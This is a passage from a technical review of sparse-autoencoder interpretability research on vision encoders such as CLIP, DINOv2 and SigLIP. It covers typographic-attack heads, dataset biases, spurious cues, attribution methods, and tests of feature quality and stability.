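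Stamping words on ImageNet-100 images lowered the Base model's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9%. Removing the eight selected heads raised it to 66.8%, and blurring the words raised it to 68.5%, so the heads account for most of the loss that blurring can undo. In the second-largest model, removing heads raised accuracy to 68.8% and blurring raised it to 79.6%, so some information about the words must reach the class token by other routes. The selection procedure may also have left out heads that respond to text but are needed for other tasks.

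CLIP is also worse at reading without the selected heads. On the IIIT5K word-recognition test, with the smaller list of possible words, the Base model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest model's fell from 74.8% to 54.5%.

### A dictionary for each head

A head's attention shows which patches it takes information from but not what information it passes on. For example, a head could attend to a sign and pass on its colour. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the heads' outputs in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. Each head has its own list of sparse features, and a shared decoder uses the features from all heads in a layer to predict that layer's attention output.

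Clarity, one of two measures used to separate features for lettering from features for objects, is high when CLIP gives similar embeddings to the images that activate a feature. A mallard feature therefore has high Clarity, while a lettering feature may have low Clarity because it responds to images as different as a book cover and a street sign.

The second measure is a text attribution score. The researchers shrink an image, add a word along one side and calculate how the feature would change if the head paid slightly more attention to each patch:

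attribution of patch j = aⱼ × (gⱼ − b)

text attribution score = T / (T + O)

Here aⱼ is the class token's attention to patch j, gⱼ is how strongly the patch's content matches the feature, and b is the attention-weighted average of gⱼ. T is the mean attribution over text patches and O is the mean over other patches, with negative values counted as zero.

Suppose a head divides its attention between three patches. A text patch receives 0.5 and has a match of 6, an object patch receives 0.2 and has a match of 5, and a background patch receives 0.3 and has a match of 0. The weighted average b is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The attributions are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the text, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the object and −1.2 for the background, which counts as zero. T is 1, O is 0.1, and the score is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

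Lettering features respond to product labels, book typography, watermarks and engraved plaques, and their scores can differ greatly from those of object features. In ViT-B/16, two lettering features both have a text attribution score of 0.92, with Clarity of 0.23 and 0.27, while two object features have text attribution scores of 0.07 and 0.08, with Clarity of 0.70 and 0.72.

These examples come from the extremes, so they don't establish that heads fall into two distinct groups. Many heads have intermediate scores, and Liu and colleagues leave them unclassified. In all 29 of the late layers they compared, heads with higher text attribution tend to have lower Clarity, which supports some division of labour between heads.

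The dictionary's design also contributes to the separation, because each feature can use information from only one head. An ordinary dictionary of the same size, trained on all heads together, reconstructed the attention output more accurately, and its features drew on many heads at once. This may help explain why an ordinary dictionary for SigLIP has one feature for both drawn and written stars, although the studies also used different encoders and vectors.

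### Script or particular words?

To test whether the text heads respond to readable words, Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled characters and ranked the heads again. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in the larger ViT-H/14. The heads therefore respond mainly to the visual form of writing.

In ViT-B/16, replacing the text with a plain or blank border still produced a ranking of heads that predicted fairly well which ones to suppress, so some of its supposed text heads may respond to borders as well as writing. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing gave a much poorer ranking, so its text heads are more specific to writing.

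A head can respond to almost any writing while individual features within it respond to particular words. The researchers stamped 100 words on a set of 2,500 images and looked at the features that responded to text. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of these features had the same word on at least half of their ten top images. In the late layers of ViT-H/14, the share was between 49% and 78%. The test did not include photographs of the things the words name, so some of these features could be for a subject rather than for the written word, like the star feature in SigLIP.

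The stamped words also revealed a weakness in Clarity, which compares images by their CLIP embeddings. CLIP places images with the same word close together, so a lettering feature appears to have a clear visual subject even if its images don't look alike. With no added text, the Clarity ranking of ViT-B/16's heads had a correlation of 0.61 with the measured benefit of suppressing each one. The correlation fell to 0.17 when only five different words were stamped on the images. It was 0.59 when the same top images were compared with DINOv2 embeddings instead.

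### What suppressing the heads shows

Liu and colleagues suppressed the text heads by directing all of the class token's attention in those heads back to itself. They compared their two selection methods with their own rerun of Dyslexify, which selects heads by attention. The table gives averages over the five models:

| Heads selected by | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
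| None suppressed | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Attention to text | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Low Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| High text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Looking at what the heads pass on gives a clear advantage on Disentangling, a smaller one on RTA-100, and little on PAINT, where Hufe and colleagues themselves reported an average of 72.2% with more data for selecting heads. The largest model lost 3.3 points on clean images when the heads were selected by Clarity, a drop that is not visible in the averages. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but also removed some of the protection on the three test sets.

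The effect depends on which heads are suppressed. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads, matching the low-Clarity set in size and layers. On ImageNet images with added text, suppressing random heads changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Suppressing the low-Clarity heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than any random set did, though in the largest model the best random set came within 0.2 points.

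The right heads can also be found without a dictionary. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used random directions in each head's output instead of learned features. They calculated text attribution for each direction and averaged the scores by head. Suppressing the highest-scoring heads raised average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 71.7%, slightly more than the dictionary-based method achieved. The interventions are therefore good evidence about the heads, but they don't confirm what any particular feature represents.

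The results are also weaker in models that answer questions about images, which usually pass all the patch tokens to a language model. In Gemma-3 12B, suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy on the easiest set of attacked images from 50.7% to 51.7%, while suppressing random heads raised it to 51.8%. In InternVL3.5-8B, suppressing the text heads had almost no effect on accuracy under attack, even though one feature in the model responds clearly to typewriter keys, computer keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal.

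## Dataset traces and misleading heat maps

In Fry's gallery for the Italy feature, the dog with the ".it" watermark appears alongside a surprising number of ambulances. Fry attributes them to ImageNet, which has a class for ambulances but none for Italy, so Italian photographs can only appear under another class. The gallery for the Harry Potter feature has an unusual number of bridges for the same reason. Someone who didn't know the dataset might conclude that CLIP associates Italy with ambulances.

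Datasets are a common reason people misread features. Another is attention, which lets a feature activate in one part of an image because of something in another part, so a heat map can highlight the wrong place.

### How ImageNet shapes Fry's dictionary

ImageNet also affects which features a dictionary learns. Dogs account for 118 of its 1,000 classes, or more than one image in ten. In Fry's dictionary, dog features have much higher label entropy than features for other subjects, because their top images mix many breeds. Fry takes this as a sign that the dictionary separates the breeds poorly. But a clear feature for dogs in general, or for dogs' noses, would also have high label entropy.

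Almost all of the dictionary's features belong to a cluster whose members activate rarely and weakly, on images with little in common. Their encoder directions are nearly identical, so Fry regards the whole cluster as a single feature. Features with the same encoder direction tend to activate together. In a smaller version of the dictionary, with 16,384 features, one image activated 6,458 of them (39%), while the average image activated about 26. Such images must be very rare, because even one in 1,000 would add about 6.5 to the average.

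The cluster makes the dictionary look more varied than it is. Fry found no dead features in a test on 524,288 images, but most of the features are near-copies of each other.

Fry suspects that ImageNet is too uniform to need so many features, and planned to repeat the work on a much larger web dataset. Ghost gradients, which Fry used to revive inactive features and which resemble Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, may also be a cause. Features that learn from the same reconstruction error may end up with the same direction. Training on ImageNet without ghost gradients would show whether they contribute.

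### Three possible sources of a pattern

An odd pattern in a feature's top images can come from the encoder's training images, the dictionary's training images, or the images that researchers search for examples. Fry used ImageNet both to train the dictionary and to find examples. To identify the source, researchers can change one collection and keep the other two fixed:

| Possible source | What to change | Expected result if this is the source |
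|---|---|---|
| Images searched for examples | search another dataset with the same dictionary | the odd subjects disappear from the gallery |
| Dictionary's training images | train a new dictionary on other images | the feature changes, splits or disappears |
| Encoder's training images | use an encoder of the same design trained on other data | the new dictionary has no matching feature |

Searching another dataset is the easiest test because it requires no training. For the Italy feature, researchers could also try photographs of ambulances from other countries. If the feature stays inactive on these, ambulances appear in its gallery only because of which images were searched.

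The other two tests need a baseline, because two dictionaries can differ even when they learn from the same activations. Researchers should also train a second dictionary on the original images to measure how much changes by chance.

### Sorting features by their role in a dataset

Researchers can also use a dictionary to look for unwanted patterns in a dataset. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) does this with features from the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. For each class, it sorts the features into target, context and bias. A target feature responds to something that identifies the class, such as a sea turtle's shell. A context feature responds to something else in the images, such as a forest or the sea. A bias feature is a context feature that is unusually strong across the class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, so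 the beach feature counts as a bias.

To separate target from context features, Choi and Lim hide parts of each image and measure the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the remaining image and the class name:

necessity = (similarity for the whole image) / (similarity with the feature's patches hidden)

sufficiency = (similarity with only the feature's patches visible) / (similarity for the whole image)

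alignment score = (average necessity + average sufficiency) / 2

In one photograph of a freight car, hiding the patches where a "freight train" feature was active lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20. Hiding everything else raised it to 0.27. Necessity is therefore 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, which gives a score of about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or graffiti barely changed the similarity, and showing only those areas lowered it, so the features active there are context features. The cut-off depends on the mean and spread of the scores within the class.

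A context feature counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context features. The average covers every patch, so a large beach scores much higher than a small watermark that appears in every image. The method could therefore miss small but consistent cues.

Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 biases per class across several datasets. In ImageNet, balance beams appear mainly in gymnastics competitions, some dog breeds often appear at dog shows, and the "bridegroom" class is associated with East Asian cultural settings. In SUN397, a dataset of scenes, ice rinks are associated with New York City.

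Choi and Lim tested the method on datasets with known biases. In NICO++, each of six classes appears mostly with one background in the training images, while the test images have all six backgrounds equally often. For each class, they took the bias features and measured what share of the ten strongest test images had the expected background. This score was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method and about 17% for random images. On Waterbirds and CelebA the score was 100%, as it was for two earlier methods.

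The evidence for the newly found biases is weaker because the datasets have no labels to confirm them. GPT-4o, a language model, named each feature from only five images. For example, a feature named after a culture might respond only to one style of wedding dress.

CLIP's biases could also distort the alignment score. To test this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's similarity score for the word "albatross" was higher over the ocean (0.281) than over the forest (0.252). The method still classed the ocean as context, because the ocean feature had an alignment score of 0.83 on the ocean images, while the seabird feature scored 1.05.

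They also recalculated the alignment scores with three CLIP models trained on different web collections. The resulting categories agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they depend little on which CLIP model scores the images. But the researchers appear to have kept the same features throughout, so the test does not show whether encoders trained on different data would lead to the same dictionary.

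Finally, they divided test images by whether the target and bias features were strong or weak, and compared the accuracy of 34 ImageNet classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both features were strong, lower when only the target feature was strong, lower still when only the bias feature was strong, and lowest when both were weak. This is consistent with classifiers using cues such as beaches, but animals in unusual places may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as pose or lighting.

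### Unexpected cues in CLIP's output

A beach feature can be active on most turtle photographs without affecting whether CLIP matches them to "turtle". Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, therefore measured how much each feature contributes to CLIP's output. They trained TopK dictionaries with 30,000 features on ImageNet and applied them to the class token after the last layer. If a is the strength of a feature and y is the similarity between an image and a text, they calculate:

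relevance = a × (change in y per unit of a)

This estimates how much the similarity would fall if the feature were zero. They then compare the result with the feature's usual relevance for the class:

z = (relevance on this image − mean relevance on images of the class) / (standard deviation on images of the class)

For example, a machinery feature might have a mean relevance of 0.010 on ImageNet's images of cranes, the birds, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the feature has a strength of 5 on a photograph of a construction site, and each unit adds 0.005 to the similarity with "crane", its relevance is 0.025 and z is 3.75. Dreyer and colleagues looked at images that CLIP matched closely to a class's name even though the images didn't belong to that class. They flagged features with a z above 3 and inspected them by hand.

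Words with several meanings, such as "crane", accounted for 76 cases, and compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", accounted for 78. Another 21 involved writing in the image, and 57 involved spurious visual correlations. About two thirds of the cases therefore come from ambiguous class names rather than misleading images.

Dreyer and colleagues classified images by matching their embeddings to class names and, for comparison, by training linear classifiers on the same embeddings. Name matching was less reliable for ambiguous words and images containing writing, but spurious correlations affected it less. This makes sense because a trained classifier never uses an ambiguous name such as "crane", but it can learn to associate a background with a class from its training images. Longer class names reduced the problems with ambiguous words and compound nouns but did little to reduce the effect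 of spurious correlations.

Larger CLIP models performed better, but the comparison may favour them. The difficult images were found by looking for mistakes in ViT-B/16, so they are likely to be especially hard for that model. Some of the larger models were also trained on different data.

In the clearest test of a single cue, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. In a dictionary trained on skin images, two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other images, so the classifier was using redness as evidence against melanoma.

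The researchers then trained a new classifier while randomly shifting the embeddings along the direction for redness. This classifier lost only about 5 percentage points of accuracy on melanomas when they made the images redder. Because the encoder had not changed, much of the problem came from what the original classifier had learned from its training images.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that most features in their ViT-L/14 dictionary were weak and had low Clarity, here measured on each feature's 20 strongest images. The correlation between strength and Clarity was 0.75. Features that were active more often also tended to be clearer, which fits Fry's finding that the rarely active cluster lacked clear meaning.

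### Features active everywhere except on the animal

Unlike beach and redness features, some features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 only appear to respond to the background. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features for classification is active on most of the image but not on the object. The examples show a rabbit, a fox and a cat. If the animal is missing, the feature is inactive everywhere, so it cannot simply be a feature for grass or snow. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features because they seem to indicate that the object is present but in a different patch.

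To find out which part of the image causes the activation, they used a masking method called RISE:

1. Choose an image and a feature.
2. Hide random parts of the image.
3. Run the altered image through DINOv2 and the dictionary, and record the feature's strength.
4. Repeat with other random masks, for a total of 8,000 runs.
5. For each location, average the feature's strength over all the runs in which that location was visible.

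importance of location i = average strength of the feature over masks that leave i visible

Suppose an "Elsewhere" feature has a total strength of 10 whenever a rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and each mask has a 50% chance of hiding the rabbit. The feature's average strength is 10 over the masks that show the rabbit, but only 5 over the masks that show a particular patch of grass, because half of those masks hide the rabbit. The importance map therefore highlights the rabbit, even though the activation map highlights the grass. For an ordinary grass feature, both maps would highlight the grass.

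In Fel and colleagues' examples, the animal was always the most important area. The classifier uses the class token and the average of all patch tokens, so evidence stored in the background can still affect its answer. Fel and colleagues suggest that this helps when the animal is partly hidden, but they did not test it.

The high ranking of these features may exaggerate their effect, as with border features, because the importance formula uses average strength, which is high for a feature that covers most of the image.

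Masking also doesn't show how specific a feature is. The "Elsewhere" feature in the rabbit photograph might respond to any prominent object on a plain background. Replacing the rabbit with a fox or a chair would show whether the feature depends on the kind of object.

Ro and colleagues used shifted crops to identify context-dependent features, but that test would probably miss this behaviour. An "Elsewhere" feature would activate around the rabbit in both crops, so its map would hardly move and the test would classify the feature as local.

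### Tracing an activation back to its cause

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a feature's activation back to the input without using thousands of masks. They start from the patch where the feature is strongest and work backwards through the dictionary and the layers of CLIP. At each step, they use AttnLRP to divide the activation among the inputs that contributed to it, including those that arrived through attention. This gives a score for every patch of the original image.

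In one example image, their "Despair" feature is strongest on a patch of floor, but the method gives the highest scores to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues report that this feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so they named it "roaring face".

Among the first 100 features inspected in each layer of an open-source CLIP ViT-L/14, such mismatches were rare before layer 9, and all of those early ones involved the class token, which has no location in the image. Mismatches became more common in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The mismatched features in these later layers included "knight in armour" and "three". It makes sense that a feature for number would not match one place, since no single patch shows three objects.

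The 14% figure is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100 features, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22% because of sampling error alone, and the researchers judged by eye whether two maps disagreed. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka dictionaries, and some versions of this design train the first features in the list to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which tends to make them more general.

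Han and colleagues compared their causal scores with plain activation maps in an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches in order of rank, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. For example, suppose that adding one, two, three and four patches restores 60%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the activation when the patches are ranked by causal score, and 10%, 20%, 60% and 100% when they are ranked by the activation map. The averages are 87.5% and 47.5%, so the causal scores give the better ranking.

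Adding patches in order of their causal scores restored the activation faster than following the activation maps in every layer tested. AttnLRP also did better than three other ways of calculating the scores. The improvement was large overall but, as expected, modest for features that are active on the same patches that cause them to activate. But a mostly blank image is very different from a photograph, so the test may underrate patches that matter only in combination. For instance, adding the pills without the frowning face might do nothing to activate "Despair".

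These results also raise a problem for ConceptScope, which assumes that a feature's meaning lies in the patches where it is active. If CLIP has an "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits, hiding its active patches would remove the grass and leave the rabbit. The image's similarity to "rabbit" would barely fall, so the method would class the feature as context and perhaps as a bias. If Han and colleagues count layers from 0, their layer 22 is at the same depth as Choi and Lim's dictionary, so this could affect more than a few features. Using causal scores instead of activation maps to choose which patches to hide would reduce the problem.

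### The same patches but different properties

Even a map of the right patches doesn't show which of their properties matters, as with the features for the presence and the density of a pattern that Gu and colleagues studied. To tell such features apart, the researchers change a feature's strength and turn the edited activations back into a picture:

edited patch vector = original vector + (γ − 1) × strength × feature direction

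γ multiplies the feature's strength, so 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. The edit changes only the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total strength, and then all the patches pass through the last layer and an image decoder. If strengthening the feature produces more closely spaced markings, the feature probably tracks density.

The table gives the language model's accuracy at picking the more strongly activating photograph, this time for cars. Every row includes the feature's top images with heat maps:

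| Additional evidence | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| Reconstructed pictures | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| Images with weak activation | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Both | 74.3% | 71.0% |

As with birds, the images with weak activation helped most. The decoder may also cause some of the changes in a reconstructed picture, since it could add details that often appeared together in its training images.

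The test provides little evidence about features that are active away from their cause. Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which would remove most "Elsewhere" features. Also, if a rabbit caused a feature to activate on the surrounding grass, their method would edit the grass rather than the rabbit, so the reconstructed picture might not show what the feature depends on.

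## Tests against labels, people and retraining

Most of the features described so far were chosen as examples because someone found them easy to name from their top-activating images. Other studies score features in bulk by comparing them with human labels, asking people to judge or predict them, or retraining the dictionary and checking which features return. A baseline matters in all of these tests, because even a dictionary that has learned nothing can match some labels by chance.

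### Matching features to labelled attributes

For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used two collections of images with human labels. The bird dataset CUB lists 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast, and COCO lists 80 types of object in everyday scenes. They trained four types of dictionary on the final class tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and a small DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 features. For each attribute, they looked for the feature that was active on the same images, ignoring how strong it was:

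precision = (images with both the feature and the attribute) / (images with the feature)

recall = (images with both the feature and the attribute) / (images with the attribute)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show a striped breast. A feature that is active on 150 photographs, 120 of them striped, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.69.

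An attribute may also be spread over several features, so the researchers built small groups:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the images with the attribute, giving more weight to precision than to recall.
2. Remove the images it covers, and choose the feature that best matches the rest.
3. Treat the group as active on an image if any of its features is active there.
4. Stop when another feature no longer raises F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

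If a second feature is active on 60 other photographs, 50 of which show striped breasts, the two features together cover 170 of the 200 striped breasts with 40 false positives, and F1 rises to 0.83.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every type of dictionary. Klotz and colleagues don't count how many of the 312 bird attributes have a feature of their own. The closest figure comes from a TopK dictionary for CLIP, where they allowed groups of up to 20 features. Half of the attributes had groups of five features or fewer, and very few had groups of more than ten.

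An untrained dictionary also matches some attributes, and its score rises with its size because more features are available to match. The researchers therefore subtracted this score as a baseline. One type of dictionary for COCO scored 0.34 above the baseline with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048, which is a real but partial match. On the birds, linear classifiers trained on the same vectors did much better than any dictionary, so CLIP's output contains more information about the attributes than the features isolate.

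A clear feature can still get a low score. Four top images for "orange upperparts" all showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts, so those three counted as errors. Some labels were also wrong. The grouping rule accepts an image if any feature in the group is active, so it can't require two features at once. This is a problem if a dictionary represents a striped belly by activating one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

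### Changing one attribute at a time

The feature that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label had four top images related to tennis, one of which showed no ball. A feature for tennis would match the label fairly well because tennis photographs usually contain a ball. To separate things that often appear together, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, with changes such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 COCO pairs in which one type of object disappeared.

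They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected:

score = (average change in the group for the added attribute) − (average change in the group for the removed attribute)

Suppose that, over 100 edits from a plain to a spotted breast, the "spotted" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, an average change of 0.35. If the "plain" group has an average change of −0.25, the score is 0.60. Trained dictionaries scored well above zero, and untrained dictionaries and random activations scored close to it. This is some of the best evidence that dictionary features respond to the attributes they are named after, because it doesn't rely on a person's judgment of a gallery.

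After the edits, groups for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. The generator may have caused some of these changes, since a blind check suggested that about 10% of the bird pairs without a warning flag were faulty.

Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test. For TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. With DINOv2 the decline was milder, and one type of dictionary kept improving. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. But the bird dictionaries were trained on only about 6,000 photographs. For two of the four types, reconstruction of new bird photographs got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. The results may not apply to the dictionaries of 24,576 or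 49,152 features that other researchers trained on more than a million images.

### Do the features form a hierarchy?

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared features with WordNet, a database of word meanings that supplies ImageNet's class hierarchy. They concluded that the features recover the encoder's own system of broader and narrower categories.

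Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set a stricter test. If "rooster" is a kind of "bird", the bird feature should be active whenever the rooster feature is. They trained six types of dictionary, with about 6,144 features each, on embeddings of web images from CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2. They then linked the features with the rule that *CFM* uses to make "turtle" the parent of "turtle shell". A parent had to be active for at least 90% of the child's total strength. The table gives four of the six types:

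| Dictionary | CLIP features in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | DINOv2 features in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 (35%) | 80 | 833 (14%) |
| Trained with several values of k | 3,341 (54%) | 1,147 | 1,976 (32%) |
| Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 1,012 (16%) | 2 | 428 (7%) |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones missed. Once it has chosen "rooster", little may remain for "bird" to explain, so the two are rarely active together. An empty hierarchy therefore reflects how the dictionary assigns features and doesn't show whether CLIP represents roosters as a kind of bird.

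The second row is Zaigrajew and colleagues' design. Its hierarchy for CLIP includes some sensible branches. A bird feature leads to one for chickens, which leads to roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also leads to angels, probably because of their wings. A feature for "pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which share little except the English word, so this branch probably comes from the captions CLIP was trained on.

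About 1,700 features in that hierarchy overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the images that activate either feature activate both. Some of these pairs may be near-copies, so the hierarchy may distinguish fewer kinds of thing than its size suggests.

Grandien and colleagues tested whether parent features were more general than their children by comparing how similar each feature's images were. A more general feature should have more varied images, as pictures of birds vary more than pictures of roosters. The test is reasonable, since it correctly ordered 94% of the parent–child pairs in ImageNet's own hierarchy. Ordinary TopK dictionaries did well on it. A dictionary designed with a built-in hierarchy failed almost completely, because many of its child features had no clear meaning.

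Even sensible parent-child pairs often behave inconsistently because of absorption. A dictionary that can use only a few features at a time can save one by having the "rooster" feature also represent "bird", which leaves the bird feature inactive on roosters. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens.

Absorption limits what a gallery can reveal about a feature. Sixteen photographs of birds may correctly show that the feature responds to birds, but they don't show the birds for which it doesn't activate. Anyone using the feature to count birds or remove them from CLIP's output could miss the roosters.

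These results are compatible with those of Olson and colleagues, because a dictionary can have sensibly arranged features for birds and roosters that don't reliably activate together. Some links may also be accidental. For CLIP and DINOv2, Grandien and colleagues applied the 90% rule to whole images, where fields and cows often appear together. One feature, automatically named "asheville", mainly responded to birds in flight but had child features for plants and the moon.

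### What people can recognise and predict

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how alike a feature's images are and checked their measure against human judgements from a large user study. Their monosemanticity score compares every pair of images, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the feature strongly. If aᵢ is the feature's strength on image i, scaled from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j according to an image encoder, the version that Grandien and colleagues use is:

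monosemanticity = (sum of aᵢ × aⱼ × sᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (sum of aᵢ × aⱼ over all pairs)

Pach and colleagues found that dictionary features scored higher than CLIP's individual neurons, and that width and sparsity affected the scores most. The smaller human studies by Rao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, described earlier, also found features clearer than neurons. The user study partly supports the galleries, because people also tend to see a common subject when the score is high. But it is easier to see what some images share than to predict how a feature will respond to a new image.

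Chiaburu and colleagues tested prediction. They trained dictionaries on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels, using three datasets. For each feature, the test had four steps:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model describe every square.
2. Give a language model, Gemma, the descriptions and the feature's strengths for five top images, and ask what the feature responds to.
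3. Give Gemma that explanation and the descriptions for ten new images, five of them strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the strength in every square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

In one test on birds, the average correlation was 0.35. It fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the descriptions, so Gemma was using what the squares showed. The next table gives the range of averages over the three encoders and three datasets:

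| Dictionary | Active features per patch | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

These figures are low, but the first two dictionaries are hardly sparse, since they use thousands of active features to describe vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. The matching-pursuit dictionary, by far the sparsest, had the highest correlations for two of the three encoders. Sparsity can't fully explain the correlations, though, because ReLU did better than TopK despite using more than twice as many active features. The captions also leave out detail, so a feature for a particular kind of leaf edge would score badly if the captions mentioned only leaves.

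Chiaburu and colleagues compared Gemma with 16 people, but only on two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Most people named the subjects correctly but were less accurate at predicting how strong each feature would be. Their predictions had an average correlation with the true strengths of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma.

The study is too small to show that Gemma's scores can replace people's scores. Across 14 images, the correlation between the two was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features were also easy to name, so the comparison provides little evidence about confusing features.

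Chiaburu and colleagues also found little correlation between the prediction score and monosemanticity, but the way they calculate monosemanticity may be partly responsible. They divide by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. Suppose a feature is fully active on only 10 of 1,000 images, and those 10 have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The formula above gives 0.9, but theirs gives 0.00008 because it also counts all the pairs that contribute nothing. Their version therefore gives higher scores to features that are active on many images.

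This could also explain a contradiction in their results for DINOv2 and birds. Dictionary features did better on prediction than the encoder's own neurons, with an average correlation of 0.35 against 0.28, but scored lower on monosemanticity, 0.050 against 0.060. Repeating the comparison with the other formula would show whether the contradiction remains.

### Untrained dictionaries and pure noise

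*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that replacing trained features with untrained ones or random activations barely changed a dictionary's average monosemanticity score. The images in these datasets already resemble one another, especially in a collection made up entirely of birds, so even a random selection has fairly similar image-encoder embeddings. A high average is therefore weak evidence of monosemanticity unless it clearly exceeds the score of a random dictionary.

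This doesn't invalidate the score for single features, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its inventors didn't design it to rate whole dictionaries. A trained dictionary could have a few thousand very clear features that barely change its average score. Comparing the highest-scoring features in trained and random dictionaries would be a fairer test.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2025) ran a more unusual control in *From Noise to Narrative*. They fed images of pure noise to a pretrained vision transformer, trained dictionaries on its activations, and then looked for the real images that most activated each feature. For many late-layer features, those images still formed a coherent set, even though the dictionaries had been trained on no photographs.

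Galleries may be too easy to produce. By the late layers, the encoder has already placed similar photographs close together, so many different directions will each have similar top-scoring photographs. A gallery of dogs would then show that the encoder groups dogs, but not that it uses this particular direction to represent them. Liu and colleagues found CLIP's text heads with random directions, which supports this reading.

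Suresh and colleagues think instead that the transformer imposes its own concepts on noise, much as a person sees faces in clouds, and that the dictionary recovers those concepts. As evidence, they changed some of the features and found that the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Comparing the noise-trained features with random directions in the same late layers would test the two readings. If the random directions have equally coherent galleries, the dictionary adds little, but if the features' galleries are clearly more coherent, noise does activate meaningful parts of the model.

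Under either reading, these features can't come from the dictionary's training images, which included no photographs. This eases the worry that dictionaries merely memorise ImageNet, but it also weakens the case for taking a coherent gallery as proof that dictionary training has found one of the encoder's own units.

### Training the dictionary again

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If its features are the vision encoder's own, a second dictionary trained on the same activations from different starting weights should find most of them again. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three random starts for each of seven methods, using patch and class tokens from the second-to-last layers of CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2.

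For every two dictionaries, they paired the features one to one so that the total cosine similarity between directions was as high as possible. They also measured whether paired features were strong on the same tokens. These are the results for CLIP, with 12,288 features in each dictionary and about 128 active per token:

| Method | Similarity of directions | Correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|
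| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
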